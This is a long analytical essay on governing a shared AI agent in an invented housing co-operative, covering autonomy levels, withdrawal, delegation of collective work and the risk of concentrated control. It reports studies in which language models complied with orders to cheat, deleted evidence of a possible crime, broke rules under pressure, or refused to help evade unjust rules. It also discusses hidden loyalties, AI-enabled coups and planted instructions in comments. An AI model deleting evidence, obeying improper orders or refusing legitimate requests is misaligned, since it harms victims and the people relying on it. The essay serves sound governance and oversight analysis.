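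In both studies, the agent's usefulness was separate from its effect on the group. At Google, people gave the agent tedious administrative work, while some of them became less candid in the chat. People in both studies also judged the agent by what it did. The students' trust in AI before the course didn't predict how helpful they found the agent, and their ratings changed from session to session with its behaviour.

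The two studies differ on whether an agent can recover from a bad start. Nixon and colleagues found no sign that earlier impressions affected later ratings. But one of the Google participants learned early on "not to trust" the agent and began ignoring it. This may be because the students had to meet their agent every week, while an employee who ignores an agent won't notice when it improves. The students also rated their agent more helpful when it said more, but some people at Google wanted theirs to say much less.

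The invented co-operative should therefore ask its members each month of the trial whether the agent was useful and whether dealing with the board and the neighbours has become easier or harder. As Nixon and colleagues advise, it should also record every change to the agent's settings. Otherwise, if the answers change, nobody will know whether the reason is a shift in members' opinions or in the agent's behaviour.

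### A role for each task

A group can give its agent different degrees of autonomy for different tasks. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user. They treat it as a choice separate from ability, since even a very capable agent can ask before every step. Their five levels are named after the user's role. The last column of the table lists the co-operative's tasks at each level.

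| User's role | What the user does | Control the user needs | Task in the invented co-operative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | The agent acts only on request or with approval | Looking up a house rule for a member |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point | A common view of progress, and a way to hand work back and forth | Drafting a charter amendment with the manager |
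| Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent does most of the work | A way to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | Preparing the quarterly repairs plan |
| Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck or wants to do something consequential | Approval requests, and a say in what triggers them | Ordering repairs |
| Observer | Reads the log | An emergency off switch | Reminding members which bins to put out |

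Routine and large repairs are at the same level, but the agent asks the board about every repair above €1,000 and about a smaller one only if it gets stuck, for example because no plumber is free. The observer's role suits the bin reminders because a wrong reminder does little harm. That role would be reckless for repairs, since an observer can't correct a single order without switching off the whole agent.

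Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which is too simple for a shared agent. For example, when a member asks for a new bathroom door, she is a consultant on its width, and the three board members who vote on it are approvers. The charter should therefore assign roles by person as well as by task.

They also propose a way to find a suitable level. Testers first give the agent a set of tasks without any help. If it doesn't reach a target, they repeat the tasks with someone who only approves or refuses, then with someone who gives advice, and so on. Suppose the co-operative wants its agent to handle 95% of 40 old repair requests correctly, with ordering switched off. If the agent gets 34 right alone (85%) and 39 right with an approver (97.5%), it should start with an approver. But such a target counts all failures equally, whether the agent sends a plumber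 on the wrong day or orders an €18,000 roof.

### When to widen or narrow the agent's powers

The board should set its conditions before the trial starts, because by the end some members will like the agent and others will want to get rid of it. In the invented co-operative, a mistake could mean any repair where the agent chose the wrong trade, misread the charter or paid for something that wasn't the co-operative's responsibility. The treasurer would count these mistakes using the repair requests and the contractors' invoices. All the numbers below are illustrative.

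| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Prepares orders, which the manager checks and places | No more than two mistakes in 75 repairs |
| Small orders | Orders repairs of up to €200; the manager confirms the others | No more than two mistakes in another 75 repairs, at least 25 of them above €200 |
| Routine orders | Orders repairs of up to €1,000 | None; larger repairs always need the board |

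With 300 requests a year, 75 repairs take about three months. The next table shows how likely different agents are to pass if their mistakes are independent.

| Share of repairs the agent gets wrong | Chance of passing if the board allows no mistakes | Chance of passing if it allows two |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47% | 96% |
| 5% | 2% | 27% |
| 10% | 0.04% | 1.6% |

If the board allowed no mistakes, it would hold back a good agent more than half the time. Allowing two lets a good agent through and stops nearly all bad ones, but an agent that gets one repair in 20 wrong still has about a one-in-four chance of passing. The board may accept that risk at €200 a repair, but otherwise it needs a longer trial. It can't learn much about how the agent would handle a leaking roof from 75 correct orders for dripping taps, so it should widen the agent's powers only for the kinds of repair the agent has handled.

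Narrowing should be quicker than widening, since it usually costs only some extra work for the manager:

| What happens | What the co-operative does |
|---|---|
| The agent reveals private information or gets round a spending limit | Suspends it until the board has reviewed the case |
| It makes a third mistake within 75 repairs | Moves it back one stage |
| The vendor changes the model, or the manager adds a tool or rewrites an instruction | Returns it to drafts until it has handled 25 old requests correctly, including three for large jobs |
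| More than six of the 60 members say they write less in the group chat because of it | Lets it post there only when someone asks it a question |
| Nobody has reviewed its record for three months | Moves it back one stage |

The rule about changes adapts another proposal by Feng and colleagues. They suggest that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may work, and that the developer renew the certificate when the agent's model, tools or surroundings change. The co-operative's board can apply the same rule without a certificate. If the new model in the invented roof case split large jobs 70% of the time, three test requests would have had a 97% chance of revealing the problem.

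### Withdrawing the agent

At the end of the trial, the agent should stop unless the members vote to keep it. If it continues by default, opponents have to organise a vote to remove an agent their neighbours are already used to.

Any board member can suspend the agent, so the trial should test whether suspension works. The manager should switch the agent off on an ordinary weekday and check that its scheduled jobs stop, that it can no longer reach the mailbox or the budget, and that she can find a list of unfinished orders without asking it. Feng and colleagues leave open what should happen after somebody uses an off switch, so the co-operative should decide this itself, including who rings a plumber who is already on his way.

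Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has done. When Team Agent made a chain of edits in a shared document, users couldn't easily identify and reverse its changes. The co-operative should therefore keep copies of important documents that the agent can't edit, visibly mark the agent's edits, and practise restoring a file and cancelling an order.

Withdrawing the agent also requires someone to take over its work. If each of 25 monthly requests takes the manager 20 minutes, she needs more than eight hours a month to do the agent's work. If the board has filled those hours with other duties, it can't withdraw the agent without leaving repairs undone. The manager could handle every request herself for one week each quarter, which would also show the board how long the work takes.

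## Deciding which collective work members should keep

The manager of the invented co-operative stays in practice by handling the repair requests herself for a week each quarter. The members have no such arrangement for work they used to do together, such as deciding which large repairs to do first. If the agent drafts the list of priorities and the members only approve it, the list may be as good as before, but they may learn less about the building and about one another.

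Some critics of AI in democratic life would call this a loss even if nobody could fault the list. Applied to a shared agent, their argument runs:

1. Some of the work that members do together gives them skills, an understanding of one another, and a reason to regard the result as their own decision.
2. They get these benefits from doing the work, not from having the result.
3. If an agent does the work, they no longer get them.
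4. So an agent can leave members worse off even when its output is as good as theirs.

This loss can be worth accepting. Members who get back six evenings a year may not mind becoming a little worse at discussing matters such as gutters. But a group that compares only the quality of the two lists won't notice the loss.

### Education, legitimacy and better decisions

The political theorist Carole Pateman made the educational case in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970), arguing that people learn to take part in decisions by taking part in them, and that the workplace is an especially important place to learn. She also warned against "pseudo-participation", in which managers let workers discuss a decision that has already been made. If the co-operative's board invited comments on a repairs list after the agent had started placing the orders, that would be pseudo-participation.

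An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute extends the educational argument to what members learn about one another. It argues that people form their political views in lasting groups, where they have to negotiate with the same people repeatedly. One of its examples is the American debate over an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated at first but had to make room for patients and donors' families, who had different ideas of fairness. It took a decade to reach a compromise most of them could accept. A computer could have proposed a formula in an afternoon, but the patients would have had little reason to trust it.

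Cristina Lafont's *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) criticises, on grounds of legitimacy, proposals to let a better-informed group, such as experts or a randomly chosen assembly, decide for everyone else. Even if that group decides well, the others have to defer to it blindly, because nobody has convinced them that its reasons are good. On this view, members of the co-operative must be able to question the reasons for a decision and get it changed, but they don't have to collect the quotes or type up the list. Legitimacy therefore gives members reason to keep fewer tasks than education does.

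The epistemic argument is that people who work together make better decisions. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, describe three ways this can happen: democratic procedures pool knowledge that different people hold, make them correct one another, and give someone with an original idea the chance to lead. In the co-operative, a member on the ground floor may mention for the first time, during an argument about the roof, that the drain floods whenever the wind is from the west, which the agent couldn't have retrieved because nobody had written it down.

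This last argument doesn't fit the objection as stated, because it implies that the agent's list will be worse. That makes the argument easier to test. The members could draw up one year's list without seeing the agent's, then compare the two to see which problems each missed.

### Whether practice carries over

Pateman expected people who have a say at work to become more active citizens. Some of the best evidence for this comes from two experiments that Sherry Jueyu Wu and Elizabeth Levy Paluck published in 2020, with 97 work groups of Chinese factory workers and American university staff. In randomly chosen groups, the supervisor stepped aside for 20 minutes a week, for six weeks, while the workers discussed problems and goals. The other groups kept their usual meetings. A month later, workers who had held these discussions were less authoritarian than those in the other groups and more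 willing to take part in political, social and family decisions. This willingness may not lead them to vote, but it is striking that two hours of discussion had any effect outside the workplace.

However, a 2008 study by the Swedish political scientist Per Adman found no sign that workplace experience increased political participation. People who run meetings and give presentations at work tend to be more active in politics, but they might have been just as active in a different job. Adman used surveys that followed the same people over time, which makes it easier to tell whether their experience at work made them more active.

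In *Governable Spaces*, Schneider makes a related claim about lack of practice, arguing that online groups with all-powerful administrators make people more tolerant of autocratic technology bosses and politicians. This needs the same kind of test as Pateman's claim, since people who accept such an administrator may have been tolerant of autocrats before they joined the group.

The co-operative can leave this dispute open because it needs some members to be able to run the building when the present board steps down, and doesn't need them to become better citizens of their country. Arguing over three budgets is better preparation for taking over than approving three drafts, and it also makes it easier for members to refuse a draft.

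### What an agent displaces

An agent may take over a task without reducing the contact between members. *When Bots Join the Team* (2026) studied automated agents, or bots, in 2,991 open-source software projects. The evidence favoured the prediction that bots strengthen the interaction that holds a community together, by giving people something stable to organise around, over the prediction that bots remove it. However, the evidence is correlational, so a project may, for example, have adopted a bot because it was already becoming better organised.

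The study also suggests that the most important thing about a bot may be whether people can recognise, address and predict it. A language model that joins discussions is harder to predict than a bot that runs the same check on every piece of code. At Google, for instance, people stopped answering a colleague's call for help once Team Agent had reacted to it.

Software can also organise work and leave people to do it. *Cybernetic Governance in a Coliving House* (2025) describes a nine-bedroom house in Los Angeles that ran without managers during an 18-month experiment, with 98% occupancy and below-market rents. Each resident has to earn 100 points a month by doing chores, and a chore is worth more the longer it is neglected. If a dirty oven is worth five points on Monday and gains two a day, it is worth 13 on Friday, which may be enough for somebody to clean it. The residents still do the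 cleaning but no longer need to argue about whose turn it is, which is a loss only if they learned something from those arguments.

### The effort of managing the agent

Members may also save less work than they expect. Drawing on recent research at Metagov, a non-profit research collective, Schneider warns that AI in governance "likely just displaces effort" into managing the bots.

The Metagov paper *Online Governance Surfaces and Attention Economies* (Schneider, Nabben and colleagues, 2025) found that existing theories of how communities manage shared resources neglect how people's attention is directed and sustained (Nabben, *New Paper*). It proposes asking whether an organisation's demands on attention are appropriate, efficient and just. Its three case studies come from blockchain-based systems, so it supports the claim about bots only by analogy.

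Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* provides some more direct, though anecdotal, evidence. In June 2026 the institute and the organisers of a month-long "popup village" in California offered participants personal agents, and ended up with 239. The agents read the calendar, booked events and negotiated introductions with each other. About 20 residents wrote policies for how their agents should negotiate. The agents also helped fill people's schedules with so many promising conversations that arranging them became a burden. A shared agent can create the same kind of work.

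Suppose the invented co-operative's agent saves the manager a little over eight hours a month on 25 repair requests. She spends three hours answering its questions, the treasurer spends two checking invoices, and each of the five board members spends half an hour on approvals. These tasks take seven and a half hours in total, so the co-operative saves less than one hour a month. It has also moved four and a half hours of work from a paid manager to elected board members, who may have less time for the meetings that the agent was supposed to free them for. The group should record who spends time on the agent as well as how much time it saves.

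### The Habermas Machine

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published an experiment in *Science* on whether AI could help a group deliberate. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who based political legitimacy on reasoned discussion. Members of small groups privately wrote their opinions on a political question, and a language model used these to draft statements that the whole group might support. The participants ranked the statements and criticised the top-ranked one in writing, and the model then revised it.

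The questions covered divisive subjects such as Brexit, immigration and climate change. Kosters reports in *AI and the Cost of Democratic Coordination* that the 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in about 56% of comparisons. Participants also rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased, and the groups' views moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative UK sample.

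The participants exchanged views only through the machine. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who researches the ethics of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that this isn't deliberation at all. He thinks people come to understand one another's values through the disagreements and emotional reactions that the machine lets them avoid. He also points out that the experiment measured agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to respect, trust or understand one another better, so its results can't show whether the machine preserves the benefits in the first premise of the objection. If the invented co-operative used the machine to write a parking rule, most members might like the rule without learning why the nurse on the third floor needs the space by the door.

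A second criticism, which Wichers makes in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, is that the machine's designers built it to produce a single statement with wide support, and so decided in advance that the purpose of deliberation is agreement. The participants didn't choose the questions either. The researchers generated them with a language model and removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Wichers also cites a 2025 analysis by Nicolás Palomo Hernández, who finds the design's conception of deliberative democracy very narrow.

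Tessler and colleagues chose their approach because ordinary deliberation is slow, is hard to scale up and gives some voices more attention than others. They accepted that "a plurality of views may persist" afterwards. Wichers replies that acknowledging lasting disagreement is different from designing for it.

Wichers calls the problem "categorical", because any AI system has to optimise for something. But she approves of AI tools that map a disagreement without choosing a side, so her argument is a stronger objection to demanding a single statement than to using AI. The co-operative's agent could write the strongest case for each of two parking rules, in words that each rule's supporters accept, and leave the members to argue and vote.

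### Lazar and Manuali's test

Lazar and Manuali reviewed projects like the Habermas Machine and judged them by six democratic values. Three matter for their own sake: equal standing, control over those who exercise power, and the chance to take part. The other three are useful results: the losing side can accept the outcome, people change their minds through contact with opponents, and the group makes better decisions. The table takes their judgements on four uses of language models and applies them to the invented co-operative.

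| Use | Example in the co-operative | Lazar and Manuali's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Condensing 40 comments on the budget | Helpful if accurate, but a distorted summary can damage all six values |
| Aggregating | Writing one parking rule from everybody's wishes | May reveal a compromise, but gives the losers little reason to accept it |
| Representing | Predicting how absent members would vote | Gives up taking part and the chance to change one's mind |
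| Facilitating | Asking questions and moderating an online meeting | Mostly harmless, but probably less useful than meeting in person |

Lazar and Manuali's central argument is about people on the losing side of a decision. Somebody who loses a majority vote can see how it happened, because everyone understands the rule. If a language model makes the decision, nobody can inspect how it weighed their views, and running it again may give a different answer. A member might also have influenced it by hiding instructions in a comment. Lazar and Manuali conclude that procedures for settling conflicts of interest should be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge, and that language models do not meet these standards.

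This argument is much stronger against letting the agent's text settle the parking dispute than against letting the agent propose a rule, because members can still vote on a proposal. Lazar and Manuali doubt that such proposals add much, since real political debate already produces plenty of options. That may be true of a country, but a co-operative of 60 people may have only one proposal because only one member had time to write one.

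Some of their evidence concerns older models. In a 2023 test they cite, models summarised public comments for an American government agency and often made small changes that significantly altered the meaning. They also cite evidence that models capture common points better than rare ones. Newer models may do better, but a group should still check their summaries, because a rare comment may come from the one member whom a proposal would seriously harm.

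Their objection to AI representatives would stand even if the models made perfect predictions. A system that predicts a member's vote from her earlier answers treats her opinions as fixed. If she had gone to the meeting, she might have heard from the nurse and changed her mind.

The Californian village tried something similar. Residents created 82 AI personas called Sims and could give each one written values and a speaking style. In ten rounds, the Sims assessed proposals, and an algorithm combined their assessments to allocate $1,000 at a time from a community fund. The money went to projects including 3D-printer filament, a sauna and a hat made from recycled fishing nets. One owner said their Sim voted much as they would have, while another had to correct a vote. Nobody asked the owners to confirm the final allocation before the system recorded it.

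Cosmos Institute concludes, much as Pateman does, that a person can be better represented while reading fewer proposals, hearing fewer opposing arguments and taking less responsibility for the result. The experiment can't confirm this worry, because it had no comparison group and didn't measure what residents learned. The organisers want to compare activities that people lead, activities that agents lead with people's approval, and a mixture of the two.

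### Who is missing from the meeting

The objection is weakest where few people did the work before the agent. If 12 of the co-operative's 60 members attend the budget meeting, only those 12 practise budgeting and have a say in the result. It is therefore unfair to compare the agent with a meeting that everyone attends.

Kosters, who helped to run the village experiment, reports that only 9% of Americans went to a public meeting about a local issue in the year to September 2023. Kosters also cites a study of planning meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns, which found that participants were more likely to be older, male, homeowners and long-standing residents. When a town discusses new flats at seven in the evening, renters may be at work and parents putting children to bed, yet officials treat whoever attends as "the public".

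Groups that avoid formal meetings can be worse. In "The Tyranny of Structurelessness", an essay from the early 1970s, the American feminist Jo Freeman described women's groups that had rejected leaders and rules. She argued that every group has a structure. If the rules are unwritten, a circle of friends makes the decisions, and the others can't challenge their power because officially it doesn't exist. Freeman wanted groups to assign tasks openly, rotate them and share information with everyone. An agent would help with that if it gave each member the same papers and the same answer about how to propose something, provided the friends didn't control the agent as well.

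An agent could also help people who lack time or confidence. Kosters imagines a parent with ten minutes between work and bedtime. The agent summarises a school budget, gives the best arguments on each side and points out that its cuts would affect her child's after-school club. She may still miss the meeting, but she can now form a view and send it. Lazar and Manuali also see promise in such help, including translation and simpler language for people who struggle with official documents.

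Suppose that in the invented co-operative the agent sends everyone such a summary, and 30 of the 48 absent members reply. The board hears from 42 people instead of 12. If replying teaches a member a quarter as much as attending would, the 30 replies are equivalent to seven and a half attendances. But if six of the 12 regulars reply instead of attending, the group loses the equivalent of four and a half attendances, which leaves a net gain of three. The result depends on how many absent members reply and how many regulars stop attending.

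The agent can also influence the people it brings in. Wichers reports a test by Sho Miyazaki and Andrew Hall in which five chatbots advised simulated left-leaning voters in Japan. The chatbots consistently recommended the Communist Party, although more moderate parties held similar positions on the issues tested. They could read the Communist Party's newspaper, but most major news outlets had blocked them.

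Another Japanese example is more encouraging. Before the 2026 lower-house election, a new party, Team Mirai, used a chatbot that answered more than 38,000 questions about the party's policies and collected over 6,000 suggestions. The party's politicians still chose which concerns to represent, and voters could judge their choices. However, a list of blocked terms limited the chatbot's answers on some issues, and the public could see the list only because the party had released parts of the code.

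Kosters himself warns that a group could automate participation until "everyone feels represented and nobody feels responsible". He wants people to confirm what an agent does in their name and to be able to appeal against it. The evidence on public meetings shows that many people are missing, but not that agents bring them back. The co-operative could test whether they do by counting how many members comment on the budget and how many attend the meeting, before and after it introduces the summaries.

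### Sorting the co-operative's tasks

A task such as "the budget" is too large to sort as a whole, because collecting figures and choosing between a lift and a playground are very different kinds of work. The members should first split it into parts and then ask five questions about each part:

1. If a perfect result arrived overnight, what would members miss about doing the work?
2. Does the work decide whose interests come first?
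3. Who does it now, and who would like to but can't?
4. Can members easily notice and reverse a mistake?
5. Would checking the agent's work take less time than doing it?

Members should keep work that involves choosing between their interests, or that gives many of them skills or relationships they would otherwise lack. The agent may still provide facts for this work. It should assist where it can remove drudgery or bring in people who are missing, and leave the valuable part to members. The group can delegate work that nobody would miss doing, as long as mistakes are easy to reverse and checking is quick.

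The table sorts six tasks in the invented co-operative.

| Task | What members would miss | Decision | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminding people about the bins | Nothing | Delegate | Sends the reminders |
| Taking minutes | A say in how the record describes a dispute | Assist | Writes a draft, which members take turns to correct |
| Comparing quotes for a large repair | Learning to judge a price and a contractor | Assist | Sets out the quotes side by side; two members recommend one to the board |
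| Setting the year's repair priorities | Hearing whose needs come last, and a reason to accept the list | Keep | Provides costs and passes on absent members' comments in full |
| Settling a noise dispute between neighbours | Understanding the person next door | Keep | Explains the house rules if both neighbours ask |
| Holding the spring garden day | Company, and knowing who lives upstairs | Keep, except for the rota | Fills the rota and orders the compost |

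An agent could write a meeting's minutes or a list of priorities in seconds. Few members would miss typing during a meeting, but a list of priorities can leave one household with a damp wall for another year. That household deserves to hear the reasons from the neighbours who voted for the list.

A person still needs to check the minutes, because a summary can turn "we agreed to ask for quotes" into "we agreed to replace the windows". A member who lost a vote should be able to correct how the minutes describe her argument. It also helps to have a different person make the corrections each time, so that different people learn what the board does.

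Other co-operatives may sort the same tasks differently. If new members usually take the minutes for a year before they feel confident enough to stand for the board, the group should keep minute-taking because it trains future board members. The members should therefore vote on the sorting themselves. When they can't agree about a task, they could do it without the agent every fourth time and see whether anyone is glad to be doing it again.

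## Preventing control from concentrating

Suppose the chairwoman of the fictional co-operative wants to put members who voted against her last in the repairs queue. If people run the queue, she needs the manager and perhaps a few volunteers to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or tell the other members. If an agent runs it, she may only need to add one line to its standing instructions.

The argument behind this worry would apply even if members gained nothing from doing the work themselves:

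1. Leaders who need many people to carry out their decisions can be checked, because those people can refuse.
2. An agent can do those people's work.
3. An agent need not refuse.
4. So whoever controls the agent gains power, even if the formal rules stay the same.

The more people a bad order needs to carry it out, the more likely it is that someone will refuse. If it needs five people and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. If each has a 50% chance of refusing, that rises to 97%. Five copies of one agent are a much weaker check, because they run on the same model and will tend to make the same choice.

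### From states to co-operatives

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this argument to states. People who seize power have always needed the co-operation of soldiers and officials, whom AI systems could replace. Davidson and colleagues warn of AI systems loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and small groups with sole access to the most capable systems.

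*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that can happen without a plot. It distinguishes explicit ways of controlling institutions, such as voting, from the implicit control people have because institutions need their work. For example, states that depend more on oil money than on taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens. If AI systems produced most of the wealth and staffed the police and the courts, elections could continue but matter less.

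Parts of this apply to a firm. Kulveit and colleagues expect strikes to become less effective when employers can use AI instead of workers, and firms that keep strict human oversight to lose business to firms that don't. A union's leaders might need fewer volunteers, so volunteers would have less power to resist a bad deal by refusing to campaign for it. The employer might also no longer fear a strike.

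The risk is smaller for a housing co-operative, which still needs its members' monthly charges and has no rival competing to run the building. Its agent mostly does one manager's work, so it removes one person who might have refused an instruction, compared with 200 when a firm automates a department of that size. The co-operative also has no army, and its members can elect another board, so the irreversible loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues fear doesn't apply.

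*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The argument about a single organisation doesn't depend on that assumption, because agents can already place orders and move records.

### Would people have refused?

Staff often carry out bad orders, but AI agents may do so more often. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a game in which people earned more by reporting higher dice rolls. In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for reporting the rolls, and 975 others were paid to follow them. When the instructions called for cheating as much as possible, about half of the people who received them refused. Four language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overwhelmingly complied.

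People are therefore a real but unreliable check. The experiment may overstate how often people would refuse at work, since no participant risked a job by refusing. It may also understate how often they would refuse, because people who would cheat at a dice game for a few cents might still refuse to leave a neighbour without heating.

People can also show less restraint when they delegate a task. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, about 95% of people were honest when they reported their own die rolls. When they had to specify which number a machine should report for each roll, about 75% were. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% were. Similarly, a board that tells its agent to "keep repair costs down" might end up neglecting the members who complain least, although no board member would have ordered that. However, the experiments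 found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to when they instructed both in ordinary language.

An agent's refusal can also protect the wrong person. Schneider's complaint about implicit feudalism was partly that technical staff can ignore a community's vote. If the co-operative's members vote to publish all repair invoices and the manager doesn't want to, an obedient agent helps the members, although the same obedience is dangerous when the wrong person controls the agent.

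### Will agents refuse?

*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested 16 models in a simulated company. The agent's job was to monitor staff messages, obey the chief executive and protect profits. In those messages, an employee wrote that he had found fraud. After meeting the chief executive, he wrote that he was bleeding in the basement. The chief executive told the agent that the employee had been dealt with "permanently" and asked it to delete the employee's messages.

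With ten runs per model, the agents deleted evidence in 105 of 160 runs and tried to get help in only 16. Twelve models complied at least once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never did, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help every time. This was one extreme scenario, and some models may have realised that it was a test. Rivasseau ran it in January 2026, so newer models may behave differently. The study had no human comparison group.

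The differences between models are more informative than the average. GPT-4.1 deleted the evidence in all ten runs, although it comes from the same company as GPT-5.2. An agent can refuse, but whoever chooses the model decides how often it will. A manager who found her agent too scrupulous could replace it more easily than she could replace a colleague.

Written limits help, but they can fail under pressure. In tests for *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), every model's compliance with the rule fell towards zero when an employee appealed to urgency. When the agents also had an "anti-adversarial mandate", Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time, but GPT-OSS-120B complied only 63% of the time when there was no fine for breaking the rule. Köbis and colleagues got the best results from strongly worded bans on the specific kind of cheating, so somebody has to foresee each abuse. The co-operative's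 software lock on large payments doesn't depend on the model's compliance, but it fails if the person it restrains can switch it off.

A model may also refuse the wrong people. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. If the chairwoman made an improper rule that nobody could see the repairs queue, the agent might refuse to help a member get round it.

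Members can still vote, go to court or leave, but an election may be a year away, a court case costs money, and selling a flat can take months. All three also depend on somebody finding out what was done. The people who used to do the work could refuse instructions and could also tell others what they had seen, so the agent's log now has to provide that record.

### Signs that the check has weakened

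A group can test whether the argument applies to it by answering these questions before it introduces the agent and again a year later:

- **How many people would have to take part knowingly in a particular abuse?** The co-operative could work this out for paying a friend's firm, reading a member's file and delaying a critic's repairs. If the number falls from three to one, the check has weakened.
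- **What happens to improper orders?** With ordering switched off, each controller could send the agent ten of them. The board would count how many it refused and how many reached a second person.
- **Do people still question orders?** If the manager used to query a dozen board decisions a year and the agent queries two, the orders may have improved or the scrutiny may have disappeared. Somebody has to read a sample to find out which.
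- **Would a refusal to work still matter?** If the staff and volunteers stopped for two weeks and the board hardly noticed, they have lost their leverage.

If these answers don't get worse, the agent has probably not concentrated power in that group, whatever happens to states.

### Routes to capture

Someone could gain control of a shared agent without breaking any formal rule. The table pairs five ways this could happen with possible safeguards in the invented co-operative.

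| Route | What could happen | Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator access | The manager tells the agent to favour one contractor, then deletes the line before the board checks | Two people must approve any change that widens the agent's powers, and all members get notice 48 hours before it takes effect | Slower improvements, and notices that few people read |
| The agent's information | Someone removes a surveyor's critical report, so all 60 members get the same one-sided answer about the roof | Members can see the list of sources and add documents to it | Clutter, and extra work to keep private records off the list |
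| Charter edits | A minority passes small changes one at a time, ending with the abolition of appeals | Changes to the clauses on voting, appeals and stopping the agent need 40 votes | Bad clauses in these areas become harder to repair |
| Vendor changes | A new model favours certain contractors or stops refusing improper orders | The manager repeats a fixed set of tests and compares the answers with another vendor's model | A few hours of work after each change |
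| Withdrawal of service | The vendor raises its price, closes the account or ends the product | The co-operative keeps its own copies of the charter, notes and logs, and tests a replacement | A second subscription and some duplicated work |

Approval by two people gives little protection if they are friends, so the system should also send a record of each change to a place where the manager can't edit it. The delay should apply only to changes that give the agent more power.

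Someone could gain control by shaping the information the agent receives or gives out, and this may be the easiest route to overlook. If they remove the awkward documents from a folder, the agent's accurate summary of the rest can mislead the group without anyone lying. The agent could also give different members different answers. To check for this, two members who disagree about the roof could ask it the same question from their own accounts and compare the answers.

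The charter's two-thirds rule lets a third of the members rewrite it, because an amendment passes if 30 of the 60 members vote and 20 of them agree. That is reasonable for routine matters such as light bulbs, but not for clauses that protect the other 40 members. If changes to the protective clauses need 40 votes, any 21 members can block them by voting against them or not voting.

### Depending on a vendor

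The co-operative pays its vendor €100 a month, so it has little influence over the vendor's decisions. Its main protection is being able to leave. If moving to another vendor took the manager 40 hours at €30 an hour, it would cost €1,200. The vendor could then raise its price by almost €100 a month, and moving still wouldn't pay for itself within a year. If having tested copies of everything cut the move to ten hours, the vendor could raise its price by only about €25 a month before moving became worthwhile on the same basis.

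The charter is easy to move because it is in plain language, but the new model may apply it differently. The manager should run the co-operative's old test requests on the new model before she needs it. She should also keep a written procedure for ordering repairs by hand, in case both vendors fail on the same day.

A vendor also decides which orders its models refuse. These refusals can protect members from a dishonest manager, but the vendor can change the rules for all its customers at once. Hidden loyalties are harder to guard against. An agent that favours a contractor only on jobs above €5,000 could pass a hundred tests on small repairs such as dripping taps. Comparing its choices on real jobs with those of another vendor's agent would help, unless both have the same bias.

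Small organisations could also negotiate together. Fifty co-operatives that each pay €100 a month spend €60,000 a year between them, which might be enough to get a year's notice before a vendor discontinues a product. But if they all use the same vendor to get that bargaining power, a failure at that vendor would affect all fifty.

### One agent or sixty

Giving each member their own agent might prevent control from concentrating, because nobody would control all the agents. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes this for whole countries. Every citizen would have an AI agent that reflected their opinions and voted on each bill, so direct democracy would no longer require people to read thousands of pages. Citizens would decide how much freedom to give their agents and could step in on any question.

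In the co-operative, 60 agents would vote on the repairs. This would make it harder for the manager to change the result by editing one set of instructions, but it would also create three new problems.

Members may have agents of unequal quality. One may pay €200 a month for an agent that studies every contract, while her neighbour uses a free one. This matters less in voting, where each member still has one vote, than in bargaining, where the better agent may get its owner a new bathroom in return for her support. The co-operative could buy everyone the same agent, but it would then have one vendor again, and probably one administrator.

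Sixty members can deal with one shared agent through 60 connections, but if each member has a personal agent, those agents form 1,770 pairs that may need to bargain. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which favours personal "representative agents", warns that small misunderstandings can compound as agents respond to one another. If each exchange preserves a member's meaning 98% of the time, a chain of ten does so only 82% of the time. Agents may also suspect each other. In an experiment described in *Trilemma* (2026), each agent served a different employee. One agent concluded that a colleague was "doing civil disobedience" by declining a task she could do, but it didn't say so openly and asked someone else to settle the matter.

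**A common vendor.** Suppose the members favour a new playground by 35 to 25. If each member's agent independently has a one in ten chance of voting the wrong way, the expected result is still 34 to 26. But if all the agents use one model, and its bias makes six supporters' agents vote no, the playground loses 31 to 29. Choosing different vendors helps only if their models have different biases. In the Japanese test of voting advice, all five chatbots steered left-leaning voters towards the same party.

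Lavi worries most about who would set up such a system. It would need a central organiser powerful enough to build it, who would then have to give that power away. Lavi accepts that this makes the proposal almost paradoxical, and replies only that it has no chance if nobody develops it. Handing over power is less of a problem in a co-operative than in a country, because 60 neighbours can watch the board hand over the passwords.

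An agent's owner should know how well it represents her before she lets it vote. CIP suggests testing whether a person can tell an agent's choices from her own. A member could decide 20 old proposals herself and then compare her answers with the agent's. She would learn little about how it would vote on a question unlike those 20.

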